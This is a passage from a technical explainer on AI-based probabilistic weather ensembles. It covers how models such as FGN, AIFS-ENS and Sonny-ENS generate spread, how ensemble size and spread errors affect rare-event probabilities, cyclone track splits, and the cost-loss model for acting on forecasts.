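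$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}=\sqrt{2}\,c$$

With $c=1/2$, as in the formula above, the best spread is the correct one, $s=\sigma$. The older form with two members has $c=1/4$, which makes the best spread only 38% of $\sigma$, so a model trained with it would produce overconfident forecasts.

Lang and colleagues point out a weakness in the corrected form, known as the fair CRPS. If one of two members matches the truth exactly, the other can take any value without affecting the score. With a truth of 30 °C, members of 30 and 40 °C score 0, and so would members of 30 and 400 °C. They therefore trained ECMWF's model on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% older score. By the same calculation, this makes the ideal spread about 5% too small with two training members, which is a modest drawback given that the model is more stable.

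### Where the random numbers enter

A model trained on the CRPS needs a source of randomness, or all its members would be identical. Developers usually apply the CRPS separately at each place and for each variable, so the source of randomness affects whether the members look like real weather over a whole region.

Functional generative networks (FGN) are the method behind Google's WeatherNext 2. For each member and each six-hour step, FGN draws 32 random numbers and feeds the same 32 into layers throughout the network, which has much the same effect as slightly changing the network's weights. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, suggest that using so few random numbers explains why FGN's members are coherent. Only 32 numbers control the variation in an output of 87 million values, so the easiest way to forecast well everywhere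 is to vary distant places together, as the atmosphere does.

FGN's results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Averages and maxima over an area depend on how neighbouring places vary together, and FGN scored better than GenCast on at least 99% of those tested, over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. The constraint may be slightly too tight. Some of FGN's humidity maps contain a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh, and Alet and colleagues suspect that more random numbers might remove it.

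FGN also allows for uncertainty about the model itself. Its developers trained four networks separately from different random starts, and each network produces a quarter of the ensemble members. The networks can make different predictions where past weather data do not determine how the atmosphere behaves. This represents model uncertainty only roughly, because all four networks have the same design and training data and so can make the same errors. A single training run can also go wrong, and the developers had to replace one network after it produced unstable forecasts.

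ECMWF's AIFS-ENS uses the method that Lang and colleagues call AIFS-CRPS. It draws independent random numbers at every point of the network's internal grid, far more than FGN uses, so fine-scale noise can build up as the forecast runs. In early tests, contour lines on pressure-level maps became wiggly at long lead times. To prevent this, the model smooths the previous state before adding the predicted change to it.

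Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 instead handles fine-scale structure through its training score, adding a second CRPS that evaluates how strongly the weather varies at each spatial scale, from continent-wide waves down to small features. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* describes it as combining the coherent members usually associated with diffusion models with the speed of a single-pass model.

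Developers can also convert a trained single-forecast model into an ensemble model. Schreck and colleagues did this by adding noise layers and briefly retraining the model on the CRPS, which took less than 2% of the original training compute. Each member depends on a small stored set of random numbers, which forecasters can rescale to widen or narrow the ensemble without retraining.

### Good spread is not automatic

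A model trained on CRPS does not necessarily have the right spread, even though the correct distribution gets the best average CRPS. *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, shows this with an AI model of the atmosphere and versions of it trained with one component removed (ablation). In 15-day forecasts started on 52 dates in 2020, the complete model's spread was within 4% of its error from day 3 onwards.

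One version was trained on the ordinary CRPS alone, without the part of the score that evaluates spatial structure. Its spread-to-error ratio fell to 0.89–0.93 by day 5 and 0.75–0.89 by day 15. The model produced too much fine-scale noise, which contaminated the rest of the forecast as it reused its own output as input.

Another version left out the bottleneck, a design feature that shrinks the network from 800 million adjustable parameters to 46 million. This version had too little spread over the first five days, with ratios of 0.69–0.88, but recovered to within about 6% of the ideal by day 15. McGibbon and colleagues think the larger network overfitted its training data. That would explain the low spread, because a network that has partly memorised past weather makes smaller errors in training than on new weather, and so learns too small a spread.

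The two faults appeared at opposite ends of the forecast, so a check at a single lead time could have missed either one. The overall score did not reveal the fault in the version without the bottleneck, because it was still improving on held-out data when training ended. Since a model can get better on average while becoming overconfident, developers have to test the spread directly at several lead times.

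The complete model's good calibration was also limited to weather lead times. In simulations from 1940 to 2025 with observed sea temperatures, the model varied too little from year to year, and the real global average temperature was above all the members disproportionately often. When McGibbon and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but kept the observed ocean warming, the warming trend over 1980–2019 dropped to about half the real one, a reduction they consider too large to be physical. The model appears to have learned to associate carbon dioxide with warm land, but not how a warmer ocean heats the land. The model is a climate simulator, so the finding does not show that the operational forecast models WeatherNext 2 and AIFS-ENS have the same fault. However, it shows that good ten-day spread in 2020 is weak evidence about spread in a climate with a different combination of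 ocean temperature and carbon dioxide.

Cheon found more encouraging evidence when studying where an AI ensemble's spread comes from. Sonny-ENS consists of three networks with dropout, which randomly switches off some of their internal connections at every step. It uses no perturbed starting states, but its spread still closely matched its error, with an average ratio of 0.99 over lead times of 1 to 10 days.

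Cheon found that dropout introduces most of its uncertainty in the tropics, with 3.8 times as much variance within 20° of the equator as beyond 45°. The spread then grows more outside the tropics. Over three days, the spread in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, grew 4.2-fold near 50°N but only 1.5-fold at the equator. The map of this growth had a correlation of 0.91 with a map of where physical theory predicts that storms will intensify small disturbances. The training did not specify this pattern, so the network must have learned some of the physics of error growth from past weather.

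Most of that match is in the average geographic pattern of spread, but forecasters need to know whether today's spread is unusually large. Cheon tried to predict how far the three-day spread departed from its usual value at each place, using the early spread, the storm-growth theory and 100 internal features of the network. Together, these explained less than 5% of the variation in that departure for 500 hPa height and about 15% for near-surface temperature.

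Spread can also be too large. AIFS-ENS combines its learned randomness with the perturbed starting states of IFS-ENS, and outside the tropics Lang and colleagues found more spread than error for several variables. They think the likely cause is the singular vectors, which ECMWF adds to give the physics-based ensemble enough spread. The AI model's errors are smaller, so it probably doesn't need as much added spread. Early tests with weaker perturbations improved the match between spread and error. Perturbations that suit one model may therefore not suit another, even when both start from the same estimate of the atmosphere.

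### Fifty members or a thousand

Once trained, AI models can produce ensemble members with very little computing. The table gives run times and the computing used for training, which are only roughly comparable because the chips differ.

| System | Grid spacing | Run time | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 0.25° | 8 minutes for one 15-day member on one TPU | 160 TPU-days |
| AIFS-CRPS | about 0.25° | 4 minutes for one 15-day member on one GPU | 896 GPU-days |
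| FGN | 0.25° | just under 1 minute for one 15-day member on one TPU | 490 TPU-days for each of four networks |
| Sonny-ENS | 1.5° | 69 seconds for 51 members over 15 days on one GPU | 2.7 GPU-days |

Cheon's comparison lists 490 TPU-days to train FGN as a whole, but Alet and colleagues give that figure for each network, or about 1,960 in total. Even so, training happens once, and a centre that already has a trained model needs computing time only to run it.

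In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues describe WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that produces two ensembles in real time, one of 50 members and one of 1,000. For the smaller ensemble, 64 TPUs working in parallel run 16 members from each of four trained networks, and the system keeps 50 of the 64. For the larger, 256 TPUs add another 240 members from each network. At about a minute per member, the extra 960 take roughly four minutes, plus the time needed to start the system and save the results.

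A thousand members are most useful for rare events. An event with a true probability of 1% occurs on average in 0.5 members of a 50-member ensemble and in 10 members of a 1,000-member ensemble. But extra members only make the estimate of the model's own probability more precise, so if the model's spread is too small, the forecast will be overconfident even with a thousand members.

The fastest systems get much of their speed from a coarse grid. On a 1.5° grid the points are about 165 km apart at the equator, too far apart to represent the core of a cyclone or the temperature contrast between a city and the coast. MOSAIC, a model described in Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues (2026), *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, produces 24 ten-day members on such a grid in under 12 seconds. At this speed, a single machine can run huge ensembles, but forecasting the wind at one harbour requires a further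 step to recover local detail.

Coarse models can still compete on average scores. In 2022 Sonny-ENS had an average CRPS 8.3% lower than that of IFS-ENS, although FGN's was 6.3% lower than Sonny-ENS's. Part of the advantage over IFS-ENS comes from the test setup, because Sonny-ENS started from ERA5, which was also the reference for scoring, while IFS-ENS started from the analysis available in real time. When Cheon started a smaller version of Sonny-ENS from the real-time analysis, its day-one error score rose by 9–14%, though the increase was below 1.5% by day 10.

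### Who runs AI ensembles

ECMWF began running AIFS-ENS operationally on 1 July 2025, alongside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). The AI ensemble scored up to 20% better on many measures, including surface temperature, but ran on a coarser grid. A second version, which replaced the first on 12 May 2026, produces 51 members out to 15 days, four times a day, and adds ocean waves and tropical cyclone tracks. At the same time, ECMWF stopped running Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, four outside AI models it had offered as experiments.

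In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs AIGEFS, a 31-member AI ensemble based on GraphCast. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that AIGEFS uses 9% of the computing of NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS, and gives skilful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead. NOAA also combines the 31 AI members with the 31 physics-based ones in a 62-member hybrid, HGEFS. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, the hybrid consistently outperforms both ensembles. This is good evidence for keeping both kinds of model, since pooling helps most when their errors differ.

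Google, the main company in this group, issues forecasts from the operational version of GenCast and from WeatherNext 2, as well as the real-time cyclone ensembles. Staff of the US National Hurricane Center and the Met Office co-authored the paper on WeatherNext Cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that operational AI models, as a group, improved on IFS-ENS more near cyclones than over the whole globe.

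### What AI ensembles still take from physics

Running an AI ensemble takes little computing, but the data it depends on come from physics-based models and from observations that public agencies collect. GenCast, FGN and AIFS-ENS were trained on ERA5, which ECMWF made with its 2016 forecast model. Google and ECMWF then fine-tuned their operational versions on ECMWF's more recent analyses, which are real-time estimates of the atmosphere. NOAA did the same for AIGEFS with its own analyses.

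AI ensembles still depend on physics-based ones for the starting state of each new forecast. AIFS-ENS takes its starting states from IFS-ENS, and AIGEFS takes them from GEFS. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* concludes that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, so will the data, starting states and benchmarks on which AI forecasting relies. A gap in satellite or balloon observations would also worsen the starting states of both kinds of ensemble.

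Some researchers are trying to remove the physics-based step with systems such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather, which learn to forecast directly from observations. In late 2024, Lang and colleagues judged that such approaches did not yet outperform physics-based data assimilation. According to the 2026 review, even these systems use observational products with physical modelling built in.

Agreement between ensembles is also weaker evidence when they share starting states. If AIFS-ENS and IFS-ENS both give a 30% chance of dangerous heat, the two forecasts are not independent, because they started from the same estimate of the atmosphere's state. The hybrid HGEFS has the same limit. Its two halves use different models, which helps with errors that develop during the forecast. But if a young storm over a poorly observed part of the ocean is missing from the starting states, all 62 members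 may fail to forecast it.

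## Turning members into a probability, and why spread errors matter most for rare events

The simplest estimate of the probability, as in the ten-member example, is $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of members past the threshold and $n$ is the total number of members. This needs no assumption about the shape of the forecast distribution. But the result depends on which members the system happened to produce and, for rare events, on whether those members have the right spread.

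### Sampling error and ensemble size

Let $p$ be the share of members that would pass the threshold if the same model could run infinitely many. A count from $n$ members then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the example city, three of ten members pass 35 °C, which gives an estimated probability of 30% with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Another ten members from the same model could easily give 20% or 40%.

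Much of the day-to-day movement in a small ensemble's probabilities is therefore noise. In one example from *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026), 90% of ten-member forecasts gave probabilities between 10% and 60%. With 100 members, the range narrowed to 19–41%. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes one case from an AI ensemble in which 10 of 58 members forecast extreme heat near Shreveport, Louisiana (17%, with a 95% interval of 8.6–28%). In the full set of 7,424 members, the figure was 18% (17.1–18.9%).

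For rare events, the main risk is that no member contains the event. An event with a 2% chance is absent from all 50 members of an ensemble 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$), but from all 1,000 members of a larger one less than once in 100 million forecasts. A forecaster who sees the event in none of 50 members can only conclude that the model's probability is probably below about 6%, which may still be high enough for a flood barrier operator or a hospital to act on.

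The precision of a small probability depends only on how many members pass the threshold. With $n$ members and an event of probability $p$, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Estimating the probability to within 10% therefore takes about 100 members past the threshold, or an ensemble of about 5,000 for a 2% event. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (2025) applies the same rule to climate simulations, where estimating the chance of a once-a-century storm to within 10% takes about 10,000 simulated years. With only eight members, the standard error on a 5% chance is 7.7 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself (*Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, 2026).

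Craig, Puh and colleagues (2022) found that ensembles of the usual size were good enough for estimating the mean and spread, in *Distributions and convergence of forecast variables in a 1,000-member convection-permitting ensemble*. They ran 1,000 members over Germany on a 3 km grid during a stormy spell in 2016, then drew smaller ensembles from them. The error of the ensemble mean shrank with $1/\sqrt{n}$ even below ten members. The error of the standard deviation needed up to 100 members to follow that pattern, and the error of the 95th percentile showed no clear sign of it even with all 1,000. For rain above 5 mm an hour, more than half of the ensembles with 40 members or fewer gave a probability of zero. The forecasts covered only 14 hours and one type of weather, so the exact sizes won't apply to a ten-day heat forecast, but the mean will probably still need the fewest members and the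 extremes the most.

Forecasters can sometimes effectively enlarge a small ensemble by also counting nearby grid points. Craig and colleagues tried this with a 45 km neighbourhood of 315 points. Because neighbouring points tend to get the same weather, this was equivalent to only about three times as many members for average rainfall and humidity, and it helped little for temperature in the middle atmosphere. It also changed the estimates where the neighbourhood included places with heavier rain. Wind estimates for a harbour next to a mountainous coast would have the same problem.

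### How an error in the spread changes the probability

Suppose the possible temperatures for one afternoon follow a bell curve. The chance of passing the threshold $T$ is then $P=1-\Phi(z)$ with $z=(T-\mu)/\sigma$, as in the earlier formula for a city's climate, but $\mu$ and $\sigma$ now describe the forecast for a single day. If the ensemble's spread is only $r\sigma$, the threshold appears to be $z/r$ standard deviations from the mean. If the spread is right but the mean is too low by $b\sigma$, the threshold appears to be $z+b$ standard deviations from the mean. The table compares a spread that is 20% too small ($r=0.8$) with a mean that is 0.2 standard deviations too low ($b=0.2$).

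| Threshold above the true mean | True probability | Spread 20% too small | Mean 0.2 standard deviations too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 2.28% | 0.62% | 1.39% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.0088% | 0.069% |

With too little spread, the probability falls to two thirds of its true value for a threshold 1 standard deviation from the mean, about a quarter at 2 and about a fifteenth at 3. Spread makes no difference when the threshold is at the mean. The error in the mean halves the probability at 3 standard deviations. The spread error has a larger effect at distant thresholds because it multiplies the distance to the threshold, while the error in the mean adds the same amount at every distance.

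For small errors, calculus gives the percentage change in the probability for each 1% change in the spread:

$$\frac{\partial \ln P}{\partial \ln \sigma}=\frac{z\,\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is again the height of the bell curve. The value is 0 at the mean, 1.5 at 1 standard deviation, 4.7 at 2 and 9.8 at 3, so it grows roughly with the square of the distance.

Even a spread that looks good can therefore be too small for the tail. If it is 5% too small, the ensemble gives an event 3 standard deviations from the mean only 59% of its true probability. ECMWF's mixed training score alone would cause a shortfall of about 5%, as calculated earlier, and most checks of average spread would miss it. Wessel and colleagues report a more serious gap for IFS-ENS land temperatures, with a ratio of spread to error of 0.88 at five days. If that gap came entirely from too little spread, the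 ensemble would give half the true probability at 2 standard deviations and a quarter at 3. Some of it is probably a cold bias, so the effect of spread is probably smaller than this.

Too much spread gives rare events too high a probability. A spread 20% too large doubles the forecast probability of an event 2 standard deviations from the mean and multiplies it by 4.6 for an event 3 standard deviations away, which means more false alarms. For an event that is more likely than not, the error reverses, so an ensemble with too little spread gives too high a probability.

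### When an error in the mean matters more

The two errors have the same effect when

$$b=z\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)$$

With a spread 20% too small, this gives $z=4b$. The spread error therefore matters more than the mean error for thresholds beyond 0.8 standard deviations if the mean is 0.2 standard deviations too low, and beyond 2 standard deviations if the mean is 0.5 too low.

In the example city, the forecast mean is 33 °C and the spread is 2.9 °C. A bell curve with those values gives a 25% chance of passing 35 °C, close to the 30% from counting members. The correct chance is 29% if the ensemble's spread is 20% too small, and 37% if its mean is 1 °C too low, so the error in the mean matters more for the decision about cooling centres. None of the ten members reaches 40 °C, but the bell curve gives a 0.9% chance of passing it. Correcting the spread raises that to 2.9%, while correcting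 the mean raises it to 2.1%. The two corrections have the same effect at 38 °C.

The effect of a spread error depends on how far the threshold is from the forecast mean, and a temperature that would be a local record can be close to that mean. Van Velthoven and colleagues use an example with a forecast mean of 41 °C, a standard deviation of 1 °C and a historical record of 40 °C. The chance of a new record is 84%. If the true standard deviation were 1.25 °C, the chance would be 79%, which would hardly change anyone's plans, but if the true mean were half a degree lower, it would be 69%. As a heatwave approaches and the members converge on it, the mean becomes more important to check than the spread. The spread matters most several days earlier, when only a few members forecast a record.

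In forecasts of cyclone intensity, bias can be so large that adjusting the spread barely helps. *AIFS-TC* (2026) presents a correction for ECMWF's AI model AIFS, whose grid is too coarse to resolve a storm's core. In the three storms it plots, raw AIFS never exceeds tropical-storm strength, although one of them, Hurricane Melissa, reached Category 5. For rapid intensification, conventionally a gain of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, the average error of raw AIFS was 71 knots. The correction cut it to 21 knots, similar to the official forecasts. Suppose a storm will reach 100 knots, but the ensemble centres on 40 knots with a spread of 10. The forecast chance of 64-knot winds is then 0.8%. Widening the spread by a fifth raises it only to 2.3%, although the storm is almost certain to pass that threshold.

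In real forecasts it is often hard to tell an error in the spread from an error in the mean. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared the probabilities in two-day forecasts with observed frequencies for heat at least two local standard deviations above the old record. On average, WeatherNext 2's probabilities were 0.68 times the observed frequency and IFS-ENS's were 8.3 times. Only 28 such cases occurred, many of them perhaps in the same heatwaves, and the ERA5 records may be a poor reference for IFS-ENS because its model climate differs. But the formula does predict large factors. For an event 3 standard deviations above the mean, either a spread 4% too small or a mean 0.12 standard deviations too low would give a ratio of about 0.7.

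### Where the bell curve fails

Temperature forecasts are often close enough to a bell curve for these calculations to be useful. Craig and colleagues found near-normal distributions for temperature, wind and pressure, but strongly skewed ones for rain and distributions with two or three peaks for humidity. Cyclone forecasts can depart from a bell curve in both ways, because their tracks can split and their intensity can be skewed.

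Suppose 60% of the members take a storm to a point 300 km west of a headland and 40% to a point 300 km east of it, with a standard deviation of 50 km within each group. The mean is 60 km west of the headland and the overall standard deviation is 298 km. A bell curve with those values gives a port at the mean position a 26% chance of the storm passing within 100 km. Counting members gives almost zero, because they go to one side or the other and almost none follow the mean track. For a port at the eastern landfall point, the bell curve gives 13% and counting members gives 38%.

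Such splits are uncommon. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation*, found a strong split in the forecasts of 61 out of 1,179 Northern Hemisphere storms from 2011 to 2025. The usual explanation is a col, a region of weak wind between two large weather systems that steer the storm in different directions. Prince, Moskaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of Tropical Cyclone Track Bifurcation in the Coamps-TC and GFS Ensembles*, examined 34 split forecasts from a 21-member cyclone ensemble. On average, a col lay to the north-west of the storm at the start of the forecast, and small differences in the steering wind put members in different positions relative to it.

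Zou and colleagues argue that a col is a poor guide to which storms will split. In a simplified flow with two fixed vortices, some neighbouring particles that started inside the col stayed together, while others that started outside separated. They look instead for a fate boundary, a line in the evolving wind field where particles released on opposite sides end up far apart. A col can lie on such a line, so the two explanations are compatible, but a map of the wind at one moment does not show where the line runs.

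Counting members can also fail if none of them takes one of the branches. In ECMWF forecasts issued up to 29 July 2023, every member took Typhoon Khanun to China, with little spread. On 30 July, some members turned towards Japan for the first time, and the storm then did the same. No plausible widening of the earlier ensemble would have given Japan a realistic probability, because that branch was missing entirely. Zou and colleagues report that AI models such as Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 3 have the same problem. By calculating the fate boundary, they found the Japanese branch in ECMWF's single forecast of 27 July, three days before it appeared in the ensemble. That is impressive for one storm, but forecasters would also need to know how often the method flags a branch that the storm doesn't take. The fate boundary also doesn't give a probability. Zou and colleagues suggest deliberately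 placing members on both sides of it, but each member would then need a weight so that the count doesn't exaggerate the less likely branch.

Methods that improve the mean track can make strike probabilities less accurate. Wang, Allen and Ganguly (2026), in *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction*, tested several such methods on 138 intense storms. Dropping the 20% of members farthest from the centre of the ensemble reduced the error of the mean track by 8% at short range and 16% at long range. This helps when forecasting a single track, but if the dropped members were the only ones heading for a port, the port's strike probability falls to zero. Probabilities are therefore better calculated from the full ensemble.

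Forecast intensity is skewed because most storms in an ensemble may strengthen slowly while a few strengthen very fast. Suppose 88% of members are near 60 knots, with a standard deviation of 8, and 12% are near 110 knots, with a standard deviation of 10. The mean is 66 knots and the overall standard deviation is 18. Counting members gives an 11% chance of at least 96 knots, the start of Category 3, while a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives 5%. For at least 110 knots, the chances are 6% and 0.8%. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) also starts with a bell curve, for the errors of the US National Hurricane Center's 24-hour intensity forecasts, and uses a standard deviation averaged over ten years. A single width cannot distinguish a storm about to intensify over warm, calm seas from one that is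 falling apart.

### Events that last several days

Suppose a heat plan takes effect after three days in a row above 35 °C, and the forecast gives each day a 30% chance. If the days were independent, the chance of all three would be $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. If either all three days were hot or none was, the chance would be 30%. If a hot day were followed by another hot day 70% of the time, the chance would be 14.7%.

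The forecaster can find the chance that all three days exceed 35 °C by counting the members that do so on every day. If the same three of ten members are above 35 °C each day, the chance is 30%, but if each day has a different three, it is zero, even though the daily probabilities are the same in both cases. The chance of at least one hot day is 66% if the days are independent and 30% if they are fully linked. Assuming independence when the days are linked would therefore lead a health service to underestimate the risk of a long heatwave, and a railway to overestimate the risk of any single hot afternoon.

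Jewson noted in *Do medium range ensemble forecasts give useful predictions of temporal correlations?* that a complete forecast of the next ten days' temperatures includes the distribution for each day and the dependence between days. *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026) models that dependence because a heatwave's impact depends heavily on how long it lasts. Its model links each day only to the next, which keeps it simple but may miss the effect of soils drying out over weeks.

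Counting whole members works only if each member is one continuous forecast. Statistical correction can break this continuity by adjusting each day separately. *Gradient-Boosted Generalized Linear Models for Conditional Vine Copulas* (2024) warns that forecasters sometimes then unknowingly treat the days as independent. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) describes one repair, which rearranges the corrected values according to a template. If the template is the original ensemble, the member that was hottest on Tuesday receives the hottest corrected value for Tuesday, and the other members and days are matched the same way. This keeps the daily probabilities corrected and restores multi-day hot spells, but it also preserves any errors in how the original ensemble linked the days.

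Cyclone forecasters count in the same way. *A global evaluation of multi-model ensemble tropical cyclone track probability forecasts* pools 108 members from three centres and gives the chance that a storm will pass within 120 km of a place at any time over seven days. Each member counts at most once. Suppose 27 members bring the storm that close, and 12 of those keep it there past midnight, into a second day. The probability is 25%, but adding up the daily probabilities would give 36%, because those 12 members would count twice.

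### Extrapolating the tail or running more members

When few or no members pass the threshold, a forecaster can fit a curve to the members and read the probability from its tail. A fit uses every member, including those far below the threshold, so it is much less noisy than a count. If the forecast follows a bell curve, fitting one to 50 members is about as precise as counting 127 members for a threshold 2 standard deviations above the mean, and about 620 for a threshold 3 standard deviations above it. This gain depends on the curve having the right shape. In the intensity example above, a bell curve underestimated the probability of 110-knot winds by a factor of more than seven, and adding members to the fit would not correct that.

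Statisticians usually prefer extreme value distributions, which describe the highest values in large samples and allow for different kinds of tail. They are less useful with only 50 members. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) got 95% intervals about 3 °C wide on average for temperatures with a 1-in-1,000 chance, and their estimates were slightly too cool compared with a huge ensemble of the same model. To remove the bias from estimates of a 1-in-1,000 temperature, Mahesh and colleagues needed about 3,000 members with an extreme value fit and about 7,000 without one.

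A huge ensemble avoids the need to assume a shape for the distribution. For a bell curve, Mahesh and colleagues calculate that the most extreme member is typically about 2 standard deviations from the mean in an ensemble of 50, 4 in an ensemble of 7,000 and 5 in one of about a million. Their 7,424 members took 45 minutes on 256 GPUs for each starting date, and 12 variables filled 21 terabytes. Because of these computing and storage demands, counting members directly is still a poor way to study events 5 standard deviations from the mean.

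Rare event sampling needs less computing because it perturbs the simulations that are heading towards an extreme, so that more of them get there. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* points out that the forecaster must then weight the results to correct for this deliberate bias. The method is better suited to studying one known danger than to making daily forecasts for every town.

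None of these methods corrects the spread of the model that produces the members. Suppose an event 2 standard deviations above the mean has a true chance of 2.3%, and the ensemble's spread is 20% too small. The ensemble will then give a chance of about 0.6% on average, which is 1.7 percentage points too low, however many members it has. More members reduce only the random error, from about 1.1 points with 50 members to 0.25 with 1,000.

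## Deciding when to act on a probability

In the last example, an ensemble with too little spread understated a 2.3% chance as 0.6%. The difference matters only if someone would act at one figure and not at the other. Meteorologists usually study the choice of whether to act with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century and has just two actions and two outcomes.

### The cost-loss rule

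Protection costs $C$ whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss $L$. If the chance of the event is $p$, someone who acts pays $C$ every time, and someone who doesn't act pays $pL$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

The ratio on the right is the cost-loss ratio. Richardson derives the rule in *Predictability and economic value* and points out that it works only if the probabilities are calibrated, since users take them at face value.

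Suppose a harbour has a 10% chance of damaging wind on each of 100 occasions. Moving the boats costs 1, and leaving them in damaging wind costs 50. The table gives the totals for this harbour and for one with sturdier boats, where the loss is only 5.

| Policy over 100 occasions | Loss of 50 | Loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 500 | 50 |
| Always act | 100 | 100 |
| Act when one random member contains the wind | about 460 | about 55 |

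A harbour master who sees only a single forecast follows the third policy. One member in ten predicts the wind, so the harbour master moves the boats about 10 times, at a cost of 10. The wind also comes about 10 times, but each time the single forecast has only a 10% chance of predicting it. It therefore predicts about one of these events, and the other nine cost 450.

Following one member costs an average of $pC+(1-p)\,pL$ per occasion. This is a weighted average of the cost of always acting, $C$, and the average cost of never acting, $pL$, so it can't be lower than the cheaper of those two policies if $p$ is the same on every occasion.

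The first harbour should act when the chance of damaging wind is above 2%, and the second when it is above 20%. If the forecast chance is 10%, the first should move its boats and the second should leave them, so any yes-or-no forecast would lead one of them to the wrong decision. A forecaster who turns the 10% into "no damaging wind expected" has assumed that the loss from damage is less than ten times the cost of moving the boats, usually without knowing either figure.

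Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that users with different stakes do better with a calibrated probability than with a yes-or-no message made from it. In their example, a 30% chance that the first rains of the season will give way to a dry spell may be too risky for a farmer who would lose everything, but acceptable to one with a second income.

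### Relative economic value

Real forecasts vary from day to day. Suppose that the 100 occasions consist of 20 with a 40% chance, 40 with a 4% chance and 40 with a 1% chance. The wind still comes 10 times, but the ensemble now tells the harbours which days are riskier. Relative economic value measures what that information is worth to a particular user:

$$V=\frac{E_{\text{base}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{base}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

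$E_{\text{base}}$ is the expense of always acting or never acting, whichever is cheaper. $E_{\text{perfect}}$ is the expense of acting only when the event will occur, and $E_{\text{forecast}}$ is the expense of following the forecast. A value of 1 means the forecast is as good as a perfect one, and a value of 0 means the user does no better by following it than by ignoring it.

| Expense over 100 occasions (relative value) | Loss of 50, act above 2% | Loss of 5, act above 20% |
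|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy | 100 (0) | 50 (0) |
| Perfect forecast | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |
| One random member | 347 (−2.7) | 44 (0.16) |
| Calibrated ensemble | 80 (0.22) | 30 (0.50) |
| Ensemble with spread 20% too small | 120 (−0.22) | 30 (0.50) |

The single run now has some value for the harbour with the smaller loss, because it predicts the wind more often on the riskier days. For the other harbour, relying on it is far worse than moving the boats every time.

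Richardson found the same pattern in ECMWF's forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, five days ahead, for the winter of 2001–02. The single control forecast had a value of about 0.4 for users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3, and none for users below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble had more value for everyone and helped a much wider range of users. According to NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, some users would gain nothing from the control forecast even if they used its past errors to convert it into probabilities. The ensemble does better because it also indicates which days are more predictable.

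Published estimates of a forecast's value are often upper limits. Alet and colleagues calculate the value of their AI cyclone forecasts at every possible probability threshold and report the highest, but a user has to choose a threshold beforehand. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that the value achieved can be lower if conditions change over time or if the user set the threshold from too few past cases. Warming makes a change in conditions more likely, and a shortage of past cases is hard to avoid when the events are rare.

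The formula assumes that a user without a forecast knows how often the event currently happens, but some users know less than that and others know more. In the example city, someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.02 who still used the old archive's 0.13% chance of passing 35 °C, instead of the current 2.3%, would never act without a forecast, and so would gain more from forecasts than the formula implies. For a region of India near 18°N, Aitken and colleagues calculate that historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June, but that the chance is 42% if the rains haven't started by then. A farmer can see that it hasn't rained, so comparing a forecast with the 9% exaggerates the forecast's value.

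### Why low cost-loss ratios depend on the tail

The last row of the table shows which harbour loses money from a spread error. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, a spread 20% too small lowers a forecast probability of 40% to 38%, 4% to 1.4% and 1% to 0.2%. The harbour that acts above 20% makes the same decisions as before. The harbour that acts above 2% stops moving its boats on the 40 occasions when the probability is 4%, which saves 40 but adds 80 in losses. It would do better to ignore the forecast and always act.

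Like the harbour that acts above 2%, hospitals and evacuation planners often act on small probabilities, because an extra night shift or a fleet of buses costs little compared with the deaths it might prevent. Errors in ensemble spread distort these small probabilities most.

Low ratios seem to be common. In the few studies Richardson could find, the ratio was 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for the fuel load of aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. None of these studies covers hospitals or evacuations, so the case for low ratios there is based on the size of the loss, not on measured ratios.

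Users with low ratios also need more members, because a small ensemble often misses an unlikely event. Richardson calculated that, for perfectly calibrated ensembles, going from 10 to 50 members helped all users, but beyond 50 the gains for an uncommon event went mainly to users with low ratios. If the event had a base rate of 1% and most users had low ratios, several hundred members were still worth having.

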